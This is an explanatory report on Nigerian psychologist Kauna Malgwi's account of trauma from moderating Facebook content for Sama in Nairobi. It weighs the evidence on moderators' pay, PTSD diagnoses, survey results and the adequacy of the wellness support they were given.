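# Kauna Malgwi's testimony on the psychological toll of moderating Facebook

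## Who is Kauna Malgwi, and what was her job?

Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi is a Nigerian clinical psychologist and union organiser. From 2019 to 2023 she worked in Nairobi as a Facebook content moderator, deciding whether Hausa-language posts broke the platform's rules and should be removed. Her employer was Sama, an outsourcing firm headquartered in San Francisco, rather than Meta, Facebook's parent company. Since Sama closed the operation, she has become one of the best-known people speaking publicly about how the job affects moderators, and she says it left her with post-traumatic stress disorder.

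Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a condition that clinicians diagnose after exposure to trauma. Its symptoms include intrusive memories, avoidance, changed mood and heightened alertness. Vicarious trauma is lasting psychological change caused by repeated exposure to other people's trauma. Malgwi describes it in *The Silent Toll of AI Safety* as a shift in how a person sees the world. Vicarious trauma is not itself a diagnosis, and a moderator can show it without meeting the criteria for PTSD.

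### How she came to the job

Malgwi grew up in Maiduguri, in northeastern Nigeria, where the armed group Boko Haram began its insurgency. She fled south to Abuja with her mother and aunt in 2012, according to TIME's *Kauna Malgwi* (2024), a short profile in the magazine's list of the hundred most influential people in AI. She writes in her essay that she first meant to become a doctor but grew more interested in how the mind adapts to hostile surroundings.

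An undated interview in the online magazine dingdingding describes how she got the job. The magazine gives only the name Kauna, but the interviewee's degree, language and dates match Malgwi's. She moved to Kenya in September 2018 for a master's degree at United States International University Africa. Around February 2019 somebody told her about a Hausa translation job at an NGO, and she took it to help pay the bills. She first saw the term "content moderation" in the contract, searched for it online and found no clear explanation.

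TIME has a slightly different version, in which she thought she was signing up for call-centre work. Sama disputes that it misled anyone: "All team members understood the nature of the work before starting," a spokesperson told the magazine. The mismatch between translation and call centre is real but small. Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Exposure*, a survey and interview study of African moderators, found that job descriptions sometimes used both "translation" and "customer service". (Malgwi is one of the study's co-authors, so it is not wholly independent of her.)

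The training she describes would not have told her much either. The examples were mostly still images, blurred or in black and white, and the trainers called the bloody ones rare. For the first weeks she handled only profile pictures that users had reported. Moderators rushed to finish as many as they could in the first hour because the queue was empty after that, and on some days nothing came at all. About six weeks in, the volume rose and new queues opened, one for violence and another for suicide. So even if Sama told its recruits truthfully what moderation was, Malgwi could still have had little idea of what she would be watching by the summer.

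### Meta's arrangement with Sama

Sama says that it, too, was new to content moderation. It had worked in Nairobi for several years labelling data to train AI software, for clients including Meta and Tesla. In 2019 Meta asked it to moderate content at a new hub for African languages, the Financial Times reported in 2023 in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted. Sama says its local team wanted the contract because it might otherwise have gone to the Philippines, away from people who knew the languages and cultures involved. It hired people from Burundi, Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, South Africa and Uganda, among other countries. Moderation was only ever 2 per cent of Sama's business, according to its chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez.

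The Nairobi hub was one of many sites that moderated content for Meta. Meta had an estimated 15,000 moderators at the time of the article and worked with contractors at more than 20 sites outside the United States. Software already filtered much of the material, but companies still needed people to judge context and handle cases that the software could not sort reliably. Meta also used the moderators' decisions to train its AI systems to detect similar content.

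### One shift

No single published account follows Malgwi through a working day, so what follows draws on several moderators from the same hub.

A shift typically lasted nine hours, including a one-hour break. Moderators worked two weeks of day shifts, then two weeks of night shifts. They worked through a queue of posts and videos, which they called tickets. For each ticket, they had to look at the material, decide which of Facebook's rules it broke, if any, categorize the violation, and submit the decision. Malgwi writes that a moderator has to watch a disturbing video to the end and find exactly where the violation occurs. Abdelkadir and colleagues likewise report that moderators cannot skip a ticket for being too graphic.

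The moderators who spoke to the Financial Times all complained of pressure to deal with each ticket in 50 or 55 seconds. Malgwi also refers to 50-second tasks in *From Silicon Scars to Solidarity*, a conference abstract about her later research. At that pace, a moderator would handle between about 520 and 580 tickets in eight hours. Hussein (2024), the only colleague who has published his own daily count under his name, recalls in *Who Can Stop US Tech Companies From Exploiting African Labor?* that he started at 7 a.m. and reviewed between 500 and 1,000 posts a day. His lower figure is close to that estimate, but his upper figure would leave less than half a minute for each post.

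Meta told the Financial Times that it does not mandate quotas and that reviewers "aren't pressured to make hasty decisions", though it called efficiency and effectiveness important factors in the work. Both sides could be telling the truth if Sama turned a general demand for efficiency into a number of seconds. But the Platform Cooperativism Consortium's December 2024 essay *Why Cooperatives for Content Moderators and Tech Workers in Africa?* attributes the 50 seconds to a Facebook performance indicator. The essay is a first-person account by a former Sama moderator with clinical psychology training, whose history closely fits Malgwi's. It is a worker's recollection, not a company document. Who set the number is still in dispute, but the time pressure itself is hard to doubt because so many moderators from different countries remember nearly the same number.

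The work was also secret. In the dingdingding interview, Kauna remembers noticing an "F" logo in the office corridor, being told not to photograph it, and having to sign a non-disclosure agreement shortly afterwards. The 2024 essay describes a few new workers in a room with minutes to sign and return the papers, and a clause threatening up to 20 years in jail for revealing the link to Facebook. Gonzalez says the agreements protect sensitive client data. The moderators' lawyers thought the agreements did not prevent anyone from discussing working conditions, but Kauna did not understand hers that way while she was employed. She told her mother that she reviewed Hausa-language content and told her therapists that she worked for an IT company.

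### What the job paid

Two hourly figures circulate, about $2.20 and about $1.50. They look like rival estimates of one wage, but more likely they describe different workers.

Moderators whom Sama recruited from outside Kenya earned $2.20 an hour after tax, according to the NZ Herald article. Their monthly pay was about 60,000 Kenyan shillings, including an expatriate allowance, or $564 at 2020 exchange rates. Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator at the hub, cited the same hourly rate when he sued Meta and Sama, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya* (2022).

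The $1.50 figure comes from moderators' accounts in the Data Workers' Inquiry, a research project that publishes data workers' own reports on their conditions. Zeale, a website that summarised those accounts, equates it with roughly 40,000 shillings a month after tax and does not tie it to any nationality. *'They should care about us'*, an Associated Press report in The Christian Science Monitor, says moderators had a salary of $429 a month and non-Kenyans also received an allowance. So $1.50 is most plausibly the take-home wage of a moderator without the allowance.

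Currency also accounts for some of the gap. Nine-hour shifts, five days a week, come to about 195 hours a month. At the 2020 exchange rate, 40,000 shillings was $376, or $1.93 an hour. A rate of $1.50 would require longer hours or, more likely, a conversion made after the shilling had fallen against the dollar.

It is unclear which group Malgwi was in. The 2024 essay gives $1.50, which is odd for a Nigerian if foreigners earned $2.20. My guess is that she may never have had the allowance because she was already living in Nairobi as a student when she took the job.

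Sama defends the pay as several times the Kenyan minimum wage and about what a paramedic or a graduate-level teacher earns. "These are meaningful wages," Gonzalez told the Financial Times. The newspaper's figures support the minimum-wage comparison for foreign recruits, who earned just over four times the minimum. Moderators without the allowance would have earned a lower multiple. Cori Crider of Foxglove, a London legal non-profit that supports the moderators, called $2.20 "a pittance". She was objecting to the pay for this particular work, which a comparison with the minimum wage does not really address.

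### "We log in every morning to Meta's platform"

If Sama hired and paid the moderators, Meta could say that Sama was responsible for their working conditions, and it has said that contractors are responsible for day-to-day employment. Malgwi responded to this in her Financial Times interview by describing how the working day began. "We log in every morning to Meta's platform," she said, where they were greeted with thanks for "protecting the Meta community".

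The argument that Meta was the moderators' employer is good but incomplete. Moderators applied Meta's rules in Meta's software for Meta's benefit, and Sama mostly supplied the people and the building. But logging in to Meta's software doesn't show who decided on pay, leave or dismissal, which matter a great deal in determining who the employer is. A Kenyan court ruled in 2023 that Meta was the moderators' primary employer. Meta was appealing when TIME profiled Malgwi in September 2024.

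### Her public statements

Malgwi began to speak under her own name in 2023, after Sama announced the layoffs. New Internationalist described her at a sit-in outside the Nairobi offices that May, aged 29 and hoarse from shouting for unpaid salaries. The Financial Times interview from the same year introduces her as a psychology graduate who had moderated in Hausa.

In February 2024 she testified at the European Parliament in Brussels about the work's lasting effects on her and her pride at having probably saved lives by escalating terrorist content before attacks took place. TIME put her on its AI list that September. Later that year the BBC (2024) named her one of its 100 Women, when she was a clinical psychologist and led the Content Moderators Union in Nigeria.

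Her writing since then is more clinical. *A Mental Health Intervention for Data Workers* (Malgwi, 2025) sets out a support programme for the Data Workers' Inquiry and gives her credentials as a registered clinical psychologist with a master's degree from the Nairobi university. She drew on interviews with fellow moderators, some of whom appear under pseudonyms. One of them, "Yaro", described becoming a machine that did a task every 50 seconds. His testimony is easily mistaken for hers when her report is quoted second-hand. The study by Abdelkadir and colleagues followed in 2026. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium, which promotes worker-owned online businesses, published *The Silent Toll of AI Safety* on 9 April 2026.

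The author note to that essay describes her as a doctoral student. If Malgwi wrote the 2024 essay, she had dropped out of a PhD because of a lack of money and mental health struggles. She also holds a fellowship for 2026–2027. The Platform Cooperativism Consortium says she will use it to document the mental health harm that platform work does to moderators in the Global South.

The Guardian Nigeria's *Nigerians shine in BBC 100 Women list* (2024) names Malgwi but does not quote her. That newspaper is separate from the British Guardian, which has reported on the Nairobi moderators as a group, including in a December 2024 article on more than 140 PTSD diagnoses. It is less clear whether the British paper has ever named or quoted her, and no anonymous moderator in press coverage of the case should be assumed to be her.

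### What became of the arrangement

Sama told its moderators in January 2023 that it was leaving the content moderation business. Malgwi was one of about 260 people who lost their jobs, according to TIME. TIME linked the closure to a colleague's public complaints about low pay and alleged union-busting. Sama called it an unrelated business decision.

After Sama, Facebook's next moderation contractor was Majorel, and Foxglove (2023) reported that a Kenyan court had barred Facebook from blacklisting the former Sama moderators from jobs there. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Social media moderators’ lives are getting worse* (2025) revealed that Meta had moved work to Ghana under another firm, Teleperformance, and had kept both the company and the location secret. Moderators there said they could not tell even their families who they worked for. Teleperformance replied that it offers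 a wellbeing programme and base pay of more than double the Ghanaian minimum wage.

Sama continued to do other work for Meta until 2026. On 16 April that year, it gave notice that it would lay off 1,108 people in Nairobi because Meta had ended a major contract, allAfrica's *Kenya* reported. Unlike Malgwi's Facebook moderation, this work was data annotation, including labelling footage from Meta's smart glasses, according to Ars Technica's *Meta cuts contractors who reported seeing Ray-Ban Meta users have sex* (2026). Workers had complained of having to view private recordings, and Meta said that Sama "did not meet our standards".

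## What harm does she describe, and does other evidence support it?

Malgwi has said little publicly about her own health. In the 2023 Financial Times interview that the NZ Herald reprinted, she said she was taking antidepressants. "Once you have seen it you can't unsee it," she said, adding that many of the moderators could no longer sleep. In the biography that accompanies her 2025 proposal for the Data Workers' Inquiry, she wrote that she had developed PTSD from moderating graphic violence. She has also reported diagnoses of anxiety and depression, according to Zeale's *Reports detail conditions for Kenyan workers training AI and moderating content*.

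Her three statements are consistent, and she has added details over time. None names a clinician or says when she was diagnosed. She has no obligation to share this, but without it the diagnosis rests on her word. A therapist would have struggled to diagnose PTSD while she was still at Sama, because the diagnosis requires knowing about the trauma and she was hiding the nature of her job.

### The process she describes as a clinician

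Malgwi describes symptoms in detail in *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, mostly those of other people. She reports three changes in her colleagues that she recognised from her clinical training.

Malgwi first describes hypervigilance. Moderators who spend all day looking for threats online start to see them offline too, and fear that something terrible might happen in a crowded mall. She then describes emotional numbing. Moderators become numb to get through the shift but stay numb afterwards, losing joy, intimacy and empathy along with the horror. Finally, she describes intrusive thoughts, when the images come back in dreams, at family dinners or in quiet moments.

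The moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed, all under pseudonyms, describe much the same symptoms as Malgwi. "Pauline", a South African who had removed many posts showing violence against women, gave up her evening walks and stopped using Uber because she could no longer trust anyone. "Jelani" had flashbacks and became overprotective of his small daughter, then kept his distance so as not to burden her. "Nathan" found road accidents funny and unreal while he was working, which he called a coping mechanism. These accounts support Malgwi's list of symptoms better than the order in which she says they appear, since Pauline's fear and Nathan's numbness may be different people's reactions to the same job rather than stages of one process.

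Faith Nafula Atsango, a counselling psychologist with no apparent tie to Malgwi, gives a similar explanation. In an interview for *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, she said that people who suppress their emotional responses day after day eventually stop feeling much at all (Odongo, 2026). She was speaking about moderators in general, so her account supports the theory but not any particular diagnosis.

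Malgwi thinks that earlier experience of conflict can make these harms worse. Many African moderators come from regions with recent wars and review posts in the languages of those regions, so the violence they see may be familiar. She calls the result re-traumatization. Fasica Gebrekidan, an Ethiopian moderator, faced this risk. She joined Sama shortly after fleeing her country's civil war in 2021, and told the Financial Times that she had not expected to see the victims of drone attacks every day. Malgwi's own history is similar, given Boko Haram and the Hausa queue, but she does not claim in the essay that moderating re-traumatized her.

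### What "algorithmic trauma" adds

Malgwi's term "algorithmic trauma" emphasizes how the material reaches moderators. Software selects it, sends it in large volumes and leaves them seconds to deal with it. Vicarious trauma, by contrast, can happen to a therapist who listens to one survivor at a time. Malgwi calls algorithmic trauma a "slow-motion injury" and says older ways of thinking about trauma often focus on a single shocking event.

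The term covers hypervigilance, numbing and intrusive thoughts, which are all familiar from other kinds of trauma. The new part is a claim about cause, that the same videos would do less harm if they came more slowly, in smaller numbers and with time to recover in between. That seems likely enough, and a researcher could test it by comparing moderators who see similar material at different speeds. None of the studies below makes that comparison.

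In her conference abstract, Malgwi also proposes using the term "algorithmic trauma" to organise workers in the AI supply chain and to treat psychological harm as a workplace hazard. Her argument doesn't depend on algorithmic trauma being a separate condition, just as a factory can be liable for hearing loss without a diagnosis specific to its noise.

### Does exposure through a screen count as trauma?

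The American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5, a standard manual for diagnosing mental disorders, generally excludes exposure through electronic media, television, films or pictures from its definition of PTSD, but it makes an exception for exposure at work. Repeated or extreme exposure to the details of traumatic events can then qualify, and one of the manual's examples is a police officer who repeatedly encounters details of child abuse. A moderator who has to review a video of a killing might therefore meet this criterion, though a Facebook user who stumbles on the same video would not meet it just by watching.

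This also weakens Malgwi's contrast with older frameworks a little, since the manual already allows for trauma that builds up through repetition.

The events must involve actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual violence. Much of what went through the violence and suicide queues would count, but ordinary insults or consensual nudity would not, however unpleasant they are to review. Besides exposure, the person must have at least one intrusive symptom, one form of avoidance, two negative changes in thinking or mood and two signs of heightened arousal. These symptoms must last for more than a month, cause real distress or impairment, and not be caused by drugs, alcohol or another illness.

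The three changes Malgwi describes cover most of that list but not avoidance, which a PTSD diagnosis requires. Pauline's lost evening walks might count as avoidance. So a moderator can legitimately be diagnosed with PTSD, but one who is sleepless, frightened and miserable does not necessarily have it.

### What her colleagues told her

For her 2025 proposal, Malgwi interviewed fellow moderators and found what she calls chronic exposure to traumatic content, with inadequate protection. According to Zeale, one of them, identified as Khan Rafiq, told her, "I thought I was in hell." He said he saw beheadings every day.

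In *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, she describes a pattern from her research interviews that she calls "The Normalized Nightmare". Moderators would recount horrific videos as if reporting a spreadsheet error. She reads this as both a way to survive the shift and a warning of later collapse. The first claim is convincing, and Nathan says nearly the same about himself. The second is a prediction, and to test it she would have to follow the calm moderators for some years and see whether they do worse than the visibly upset ones.

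For her conference abstract, Malgwi interviewed nine moderators from TikTok and Meta and assessed them with validated questionnaires for PTSD, anxiety and depression. All nine had symptoms of PTSD or anxiety, and she reports that the effects persisted after they left the job. She also observed that women had to deal with harassment and a lack of childcare, while men were more likely to medicate themselves under pressure to seem tough.

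Nine out of nine is a weak basis for a percentage. Even if Malgwi had picked the nine at random, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about two in three. Symptoms are also much more common than disorders. Malgwi was a colleague and union organiser as well as the researcher, which probably helped people to open up to her but makes her a poor choice as the only judge of how ill they were. Her study is most useful for its detail on how moderators experience the harm, while other people's numbers are better for estimating how common it is.

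### The diagnoses of 144 former moderators

The largest set of clinical examinations comes from Dr Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist who runs the mental health services at Nairobi's Kenyatta National Hospital. The moderators' lawyers filed his reports in court on 4 December 2024, as part of a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. The Guardian reported that more than 140 Facebook moderators had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reported that the lawsuit was still unresolved in November 2026.

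The more detailed figures are slightly different. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that 144 of the 185 people in the claim volunteered for an assessment, and that Kanyanya classed 81 per cent of those assessed as having severe PTSD. That is about 117 people. Odongo gives the same percentage for "severe or extremely severe" PTSD and also mentions diagnoses of generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder.

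Kanyanya saw the moderators about a year after they stopped working for Sama. In the affidavit quoted in The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, he said many were still in a "precarious emotional state", and many cried during the sessions and seemed to be re-traumatised as they talked. He concluded that moderating Facebook was the main cause of their conditions. Meta declined to comment on the reports because of the litigation.

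The rate of severe PTSD would be very high for any workplace even if the people who volunteered were the ones who felt worst. If none of the 41 claimants who did not volunteer had severe PTSD, the rate among all the claimants would still be 63 per cent. If the claimants also all came from the roughly 260 moderators whom Sama laid off, and nobody outside the claim had severe PTSD, the rate among those moderators would still be 45 per cent.

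If the diagnoses are right, selection can't explain them, but their accuracy is less certain. One psychiatrist made them for one side of a lawsuit, and the people he examined stood to gain compensation. The news reports do not name the scale he used or mention a second examiner. Odongo reports that at least 40 of the moderators were misusing alcohol, drugs or medication such as sleeping pills, which can themselves cause insomnia, low mood and paranoia, though an experienced psychiatrist would try to allow for this. None of this is a reason to think that the moderators were pretending, but an independent expert should repeat at least some of the assessments before anybody treats 81 per cent as a settled figure.

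Although the diagnoses make Malgwi's account much less surprising, they also can't confirm her own diagnosis, since the reports do not identify her as one of the people Kanyanya examined.

### The survey of 134 moderators

Abdelkadir and colleagues, including Malgwi, asked 134 current and former moderators from 12 African countries to complete the CORE-10, ten questions about psychological distress over the past week. The survey was not intended to diagnose anyone. A score above 20 indicates moderate-to-severe distress, and 25 or more indicates severe distress. The average was 21.9, compared with 10.69 in an earlier survey of 160 moderators in Asia, Europe and the Americas.

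| Group | Number | Mean CORE-10 | Share in the top two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Meta moderators | 49 | 25.9 | 78% |
| Former TikTok moderators | 34 | 21.1 | 47% |
| Current TikTok moderators | 44 | 17.2 | 32% |
| All African moderators surveyed | 134 | 21.9 | 55% |
| Global sample | 160 | 10.69 | not given |

Abdelkadir and colleagues present the 47 per cent as the figure for TikTok moderators in general, but it matches only the former moderators (16 of 34). Including current moderators gives 30 of 78, or 38 per cent.

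The comparison with other regions probably exaggerates the difference. More than 60 per cent of the African respondents had left moderation, and former moderators were more distressed than current ones. If most people in the global sample were still moderating, a fairer comparison is with the current TikTok moderators, who averaged 17.2. That narrows the gap from 11.2 points to 6.5, which is still large.

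The researchers also ran a regression, a statistical method that estimates how distress varies with one factor while holding the others constant. One factor was how often a moderator saw harmful content, rated on seven levels from rarely to multiple times a day. Each level up was associated with 0.9 points more distress. A moderator at the top level would therefore be expected to score about 5.4 points higher than one at the bottom who was alike in every other way the survey measured. That difference is enough to move someone from the threshold of moderate-to-severe distress into the severe band.

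One would expect this pattern if the content does harm, but the evidence is less consistent than it looks. The researchers also used a second scale, for well-being, and exposure had practically no relationship with it. Longer time working as a moderator predicted lower well-being but did not significantly predict distress. The exposure scale is also crude at the top, where two thirds of the respondents were. Someone who saw a handful of terrible videos a day could give the same answer as someone who saw two hundred, and that is the difference that matters for algorithmic trauma.

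Meta's moderators look much worse off than TikTok's in the table, but the difference shrank to a statistically insignificant 0.6 points in the regression. This is partly because the regression adjusted for whether respondents had left the job, and all the Meta respondents had. The researchers did not recruit current Meta moderators because Meta's new site was secret and they feared that the company's contractors would watch the workers there closely. The regression also adjusted for using medication or drugs to cope, which was more common among Meta moderators. But if the work drives people to medication, this adjustment hides some of the harm. The survey therefore doesn't show whether moderating for Meta was worse than moderating for TikTok or equally bad.

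The study also has more basic limits. The researchers found respondents through moderators' online groups, with help from members and the involvement of union groups, so people who had left and moved on would have been harder to reach. Respondents reported both their own exposure and their own distress, and a person who feels terrible may remember more of the bad tickets. The CORE-10 measures general distress, so a high score could reflect PTSD, depression or a desperate shortage of money.

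The three bodies of evidence are also not fully separate, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they came from unconnected groups. Malgwi worked on two of them, and the same former Sama moderators could have taken part in all three. Nathan, one of the survey's interviewees, complained that firms would not hire somebody who had sued a previous employer, which suggests that he was in the litigation.

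### What remains uncertain about the cause

The biggest gap in the evidence is that nobody measured the moderators' mental health before they started. Malgwi's own point about conflict makes this gap bigger, because if many moderators came from places with wars, some may have arrived with symptoms. The survey did not include earlier trauma in its regression, so it can't separate the effects of the job from those of earlier trauma.

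Losing the job is another possible cause. After the layoffs, some of Sama's foreign moderators went unpaid and faced eviction and possible expulsion from Kenya, which would distress anyone. In the survey, former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who hadn't. But unemployment is unlikely to be the only cause. Henry Ntege, who joined Sama in 2019 and later received diagnoses of PTSD, depression and anxiety, writes in *Shadows Over Sunshine* that he had nightmares and had mostly stopped laughing by 2022, a year before he lost his job. He is recalling this later, but he says his friends and family noticed at the time.

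The content of the symptoms may be the best evidence of their cause. A high distress score could have many causes, including unemployment, but a nightmare about a particular video has a fairly obvious source. The moderators in the lawsuit reported flashbacks and nightmares of graphic tickets, according to The Citizen, and a medical record that Stockwell describes links one moderator's frequent nightmares to the content reviewed at work. The case that moderation caused intrusive memories is therefore stronger than the case that it caused all of the depression and anxiety that came with them.

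The images may not have caused all the harm. Abdelkadir and colleagues argue that expired work permits, low pay, surveillance and poor counselling also harmed moderators. These were part of the job too, so they hardly excuse the companies, but they affect what kind of help moderators need. One interviewee with an expired permit was afraid of every police officer on the way to the shops, and blurring the videos would do little to ease that fear.

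## Was the wellness support at Sama adequate?

Sama had a wellness programme with on-site counsellors, but it probably fell well short of what moderators with PTSD needed. Malgwi provides less of the evidence for this than one might expect, because her two main criticisms of wellness support don't name Sama.

In her 2025 proposal, Malgwi wrote that data labellers and moderators get only cursory "resilience training" while executives make billions. She was addressing Meta and every other platform that benefits from their work. In *The Silent Toll of AI Safety*, she wrote that many programmes at outsourcing firms give moderators little more than a beanbag chair in a "wellness room", or 15 minutes with a counsellor who has no grasp of the technical side of the job. She compared this to "putting a Band-Aid on a broken limb".

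She may well have had Sama partly in mind, but she presents this as a finding from her research, which included TikTok moderators, so the 15 minutes may come from another firm. A Sama moderator swore in an affidavit that counsellors listened to her for 30 to 45 minutes, according to Kenya Law's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023), a ruling in the moderators' lawsuit.

### What Sama and Meta say about the programme

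Sama (2022) described its wellness programme in a public statement, which it updated after it stopped moderating. Sama said it capped the working week at 37.4 hours and required moderators to take an hour and a half of wellness and meal breaks a day. Moderators could request one-to-one counselling at any hour, as often as they liked, and team leaders were trained to accommodate these requests. Moderators also had biweekly sessions with "a qualified and licensed professional" and at least two group sessions a month. Their health insurance, which included mental health cover, began on their first day.

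Much of this is plausible. Nine-hour shifts minus an hour and a half of daily breaks come to 37.5 hours a week, almost exactly the cap. Moderators told the Financial Times that they had an hour's break, so the two sides differ by only half an hour a day. The individual sessions were feasible too, if "biweekly" means every two weeks. About 260 moderators would need 26 sessions each working day. A counsellor can fit nine 45-minute sessions into seven hours, so three counsellors could hold them all, plus others to cover the nights.

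Meta has said that it takes its responsibility to content reviewers "seriously", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reported that Meta also says it requires its contractors to provide industry-leading pay, benefits and support. But a poor programme could be "industry-leading" if competitors' programmes were worse. In a later article, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that employers always provide some mental health support, but that the moderators who had good care whenever they needed it were generally direct employees in the UK and the US. TikTok moderators at a contractor in Turkey had to use their wellness breaks to see the psychologist.

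Facebook periodically sent its own employees to Nairobi to monitor Sama's operation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of TIME's 2022 investigation.

### Could moderators actually use it?

The Standard's *Facebook moderators narrate of horror tales behind Meta's walls* reports one moderator's allegation that the company gave them no counsellors. This is hard to reconcile with the other accounts, in which moderators complain about counsellors they had met. The moderator who described the 30-to-45-minute sessions said she stood up and screamed when she first saw a killing on live video. Her colleagues told the team leader, and she was sent to a counsellor, who she said could not help her.

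Getting time away from the queue seems to have been harder. Nairobi Law Monthly's *Meta and Sama face legal action in Kenya* reports a former wellness counsellor's claim that Sama's managers regularly rejected counsellors' requests to give moderators "wellness breaks" during the day, because of the impact on productivity. This is one former employee's account, and former employees can have grudges. But the counsellor would know whether managers refused such requests, and wasn't one of the people seeking compensation for psychological harm.

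Mahlet Yilma Lemma, one of the moderators suing Meta and Sama, gives a more detailed example in her affidavit, summarised by Kenya Law. In October 2021 a consultant psychiatrist diagnosed her with insomnia related to her changing hours of sleep and recommended day shifts while she recovered. She says she told Sama's management but little changed, and that when she had asked for day shifts two years earlier, she got them for one week. She filed the psychiatrist's recommendation and her emails as exhibits, so a court can check her account more easily than most. If her account is accurate, she needed a different rota, and better counsellors would not have helped her much.

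Sama promised laid-off moderators 12 months of wellness support after their last working day. "Pauline", the South African whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed, said that after she went home the support consisted of a Kenyan telephone number, which she could not afford to call. She had moderated for Meta, but the study does not identify her employer, so it is unclear whether this was the support Sama promised.

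### Were the counsellors qualified?

Cori Crider of the legal non-profit Foxglove alleged that Sama's counsellors "are not qualified to diagnose or treat post-traumatic stress disorder". She told the Financial Times, in the article the NZ Herald reprinted, that they recommended deep breathing and finger painting. "They are not professional," she said. Sama replied that all its counsellors had professional Kenyan qualifications. The moderator who had screamed swore that the counsellors were neither psychiatrists nor psychologists.

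Crider's main allegation and Sama's reply could both be true. A counsellor can be qualified to listen to people and help them cope with stress but not to diagnose PTSD or provide therapy for it, which normally takes a psychiatrist, a clinical psychologist or a counsellor with further training in trauma. Sama therefore answered a slightly different question from the one Crider raised. Its reply does contradict her remark that the counsellors were "not professional", if she meant it literally. Sama could settle most of this by publishing the counsellors' job titles and qualifications without their names.

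A programme staffed by general counsellors could still have been adequate if they referred moderators with PTSD to specialists and Sama's insurance paid for the treatment. Breathing exercises are reasonable to offer someone who has just seen something horrible, as long as more help is available afterwards. But the same moderator swore that the insurance was "barely enough" to pay for actual treatment. Nairobi Law Monthly likewise reported that many moderators could not get a formal diagnosis because they could not afford good mental healthcare. Sama's insurance may have covered mental health, as the company says, but with a limit too low for a course of therapy, and that limit probably matters more than the counsellors' qualifications.

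A Kenyan judge sided with the moderators on this in June 2023. The court recognised that employers must provide "proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care" (Mc Laughlin, 2023, *Kenyan employment court rules that Meta must provide psychological care*). Foxglove reported that this care was to be "in place of wellness counselling", so the judge evidently did not think the counselling was enough. However, this was an interim order, which the moderators had requested to protect them until the court decided the case. Another court has since reviewed the ruling, according to Kenya Law. A judge was due to rule in the moderators' cases on 12 February 2026 but postponed the ruling (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Kenya court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta*).

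### What moderators told the 2026 study

Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed 15 moderators and report that all of them found their wellness programmes unhelpful or ineffective. Only five had moderated for Meta: Jelani, Nathan, Dinai, Pauline and Samuel. The other ten had worked on TikTok, for different outsourcing firms. Those five may not all have worked for Sama, because the study also covered Majorel, Meta's next contractor.

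| Complaint | Former Meta moderators quoted | TikTok moderators quoted |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellors leaked private information | None | Shuman, Tanisha, Zeyneb |
| Counsellors lacked relevant experience | Jelani, Nathan | Kidan |
| Group activities were unwelcome | Dinai | Shuman |
| Managers ignored counsellors' recommendations | None | Nedum |

The most serious complaint is that counsellors leaked what moderators told them, but it has the least direct bearing on Sama. Shuman said that whatever moderators told counsellors would reach managers and colleagues. Zeyneb said therapists gave information to management "and then you get victimized". Tanisha had heard of a leak from someone who then stopped discussing anything confidential. The researchers say all the moderators raised confidentiality, which would include the five from Meta, but all their quoted examples come from TikTok. Most of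 the Sama moderators in Nairobi Law Monthly's article also generally distrusted their counsellors. Their distrust isn't evidence of a leak at Sama, but moderators who suspect one will hold back in sessions whether or not it happened.

Meta's moderators made other complaints that suggest their counsellors were inexperienced. Jelani said that when he explained what he had seen, counsellors told him everything would be okay and "nothing else". Nathan has trypophobia, an aversion to clusters of small holes, and said his counsellors had never heard of it. Jelani's complaint is more worrying, since trypophobia is fairly obscure and a good therapist might have to look it up. Kidan, a TikTok moderator, had a therapist who kept asking about the worst part of an image until Kidan began to imagine it again. Some effective treatments for PTSD involve going back over the memory, but the therapist has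 to prepare the patient and allow enough time, which is difficult in the middle of a shift.

Dinai complained that moderators had to play games when they were too stressed to want to. Shuman said that some team-building took place at weekends, and that his firm made it compulsory and threatened to deduct the cost from people's salaries. But he had enjoyed his first group session, before the workplace became so tense, so the games may not have been the main problem.

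Nedum's therapist passed a message up to the head of the wellness department and was still waiting for a reply. Nedum thought therapists had to be careful about what they raised, for fear of getting into trouble themselves. The former counsellor and Yilma's affidavit are better evidence that Sama's managers ignored such advice.

All 15 interviewees were dissatisfied, which isn't very surprising. The researchers chose them partly for the detail in their survey answers, which would favour people with a lot to complain about, and Malgwi, a co-author, had designed an alternative programme. So the particular incidents are more informative than their agreement.

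### How many moderators could two counsellors see?

Tanisha also estimated how many people her TikTok contractor's therapists could see. There were at most two therapists for more than 200 moderators on shift. Each therapist worked eight hours with an hour's break and spent 20 or 30 minutes with each person. Two therapists could therefore see 42 people in 20-minute sessions, about a fifth of the moderators on shift, or 28 people (14 per cent) in 30-minute sessions.

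This sounds worse than it is, because few people need to see a therapist every day. In a five-day week, two therapists could hold 210 sessions of 20 minutes, enough for everyone on a shift of 200 to have one. But therapy for PTSD usually takes weekly sessions of about an hour, and they could hold only 70 of those. In the study's survey, 32 per cent of current TikTok moderators had at least moderate-to-severe distress, which would be 64 people on a shift of 200. If they all needed weekly therapy, they would fill 64 of those 70 sessions, leaving little time for emergencies or breaks. Two therapists are enough for brief check-ins but not for treating many people.

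Sama may have had more counsellors per moderator, or fewer, so Tanisha's figures can't show that its programme was too small.

### A service that moderators liked

Moderators elsewhere have been much more positive. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. Of those surveyed, 60.6 per cent said the wellbeing service made them feel valued or heard, and 40 per cent thought it had improved their mental health. Abdelkadir and colleagues used the same 160 people as their global sample and describe the employer as an Asian outsourcing firm, but more than a third of the respondents were in North America.

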